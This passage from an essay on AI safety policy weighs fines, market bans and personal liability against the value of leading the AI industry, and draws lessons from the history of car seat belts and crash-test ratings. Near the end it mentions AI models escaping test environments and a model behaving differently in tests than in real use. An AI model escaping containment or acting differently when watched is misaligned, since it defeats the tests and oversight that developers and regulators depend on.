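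However, research can make safeguards cheaper, and penalties give developers a reason to fund it. Public concern about radiation overdoses gave the makers of CT scanners a similar reason. A developer can choose whether to give its next batch of chips to safety researchers or use them for a larger model. But the research might produce nothing, and a solution that takes ten years to find would do little for a model released next year.

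A developer without a technical solution can still delay training, refuse to release a model or restrict what the model can access. Incentives can therefore reduce danger even when they cannot produce a new safeguard, but such restraint usually costs a developer more than adding a filter or a parental control.

### When leading is worth more than the penalty

Critics told Mills that trillions of dollars in incentives to move quickly will always outweigh the pressure to slow down. She quotes a September post in which President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and many investors seem to agree with him.

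Suppose leading the industry is worth $1 trillion, and skipping a safeguard raises a developer's chance of leading by one percentage point. Skipping it is then worth $10 billion. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to deter the developer. The EU limits fines to 3 per cent of annual turnover, so a company would need turnover of about $667 billion a year to face a fine of $20 billion. That is nearly ten times Anthropic's annualised turnover in the third quarter of 2026.

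A ban from a market works differently because it takes away part of the prize. If a fifth of the $1 trillion comes from one region, permanent exclusion from that region costs the leader $200 billion, so a 5 per cent chance of exclusion would cancel the $10 billion gain from skipping the safeguard. If the prize were $5 trillion, the gain and the expected loss would both be five times as large, and a 5 per cent chance would still cancel the gain.

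A threat to ban a model is hard to make believable, because a government that depends on the model harms itself by banning it and may also worry that a ban will help a foreign rival. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

Sales bans also affect only the part of a developer's reward that comes from sales. A developer that expects to win by using AI to design better AI could lose a regional market and carry on. To influence that developer, a government would need power over how it trains its models and uses them internally, or over the supply of chips.

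Governments could also penalize individuals. Mills notes that some people, including Trump, expect civil or criminal liability to make companies careful. A prison sentence does not get longer as the company becomes more valuable, but an executive cannot settle it with the company's profits. Prosecutors would still have to prove personal wrongdoing, which is difficult when hundreds of people contributed to a decision and nobody fully understands the model.

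### What happened with seat belts

Car safety provides several decades of evidence about whether customers or laws make an industry safer. In 1956 Ford promoted safety features under the name Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9. According to Arbel, the campaign gave Ford no advantage over its competitors. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about Robert McNamara, the executive who had championed the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." One year of sales is weak evidence, since buyers also cared about engines and styling, but the industry concluded that safety did not sell.

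Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. Volvo says that seat belts have saved more than a million lives. The company went on to build one of the best-known car brands around safety, so Ford's experience was not universal. But Volvo remained small in the American market, and selection alone would have taken a very long time to put its belts in most American cars.

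The government moved only slightly faster. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, nine years after Volvo's invention, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them. Other states followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now do.

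The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent. If people who wear belts and people who don't face similar risks, belts reduce deaths by about 6 per cent when one person in seven wears them and by about 40 per cent when nine in ten do. Most of the benefit thus came from getting more people to wear belts that were already in their cars. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated that belts saved about 330,000 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, more than half of the 613,000 saved by all the technologies in the study.

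Crash-test ratings later made it easier for buyers to recognise safer cars. NHTSA began publishing results with cars from the 1979 model year, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced its own frontal ratings in 1995. The institute found that drivers of cars with its top frontal rating were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest. That figure compares cars with different ratings, so it does not prove that publishing the ratings made cars safer. But few cars earned the top rating at first and nearly all new ones do now, which is consistent with manufacturers designing cars to pass.

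The history of car safety partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. Incentives worked, but they took decades and needed an invention, two kinds of law and a trustworthy test. Protection for people outside the car came even later. In 2024, 56 years after the belt requirement took effect, NHTSA was still only proposing a standard to protect pedestrians' heads when a car hits them.

### Why rare catastrophes are harder

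Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so researchers can compare cars with and without a safeguard and measure the difference within a few years. They could collect similar evidence about frequent AI harms, such as bad medical advice or fake intimate images, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened.

After n independent trials without a disaster, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, researchers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Nine developers, each running one system, would take more than 3,300 years to provide that evidence, and they could not change their systems in the meantime.

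Car makers can measure safety before anyone dies by crashing a car into a wall and recording the forces on a dummy. AI developers have partial equivalents in simulated attacks and in near misses such as the summer's escapes from test environments. A regulator could penalise a developer for near misses long before anyone died, which is probably the closest AI can come to a crash-test rating. But a near miss is informative only if it has the same causes as the disaster it is used to predict. Unlike a dummy, a model may also behave differently in a test than in real use.
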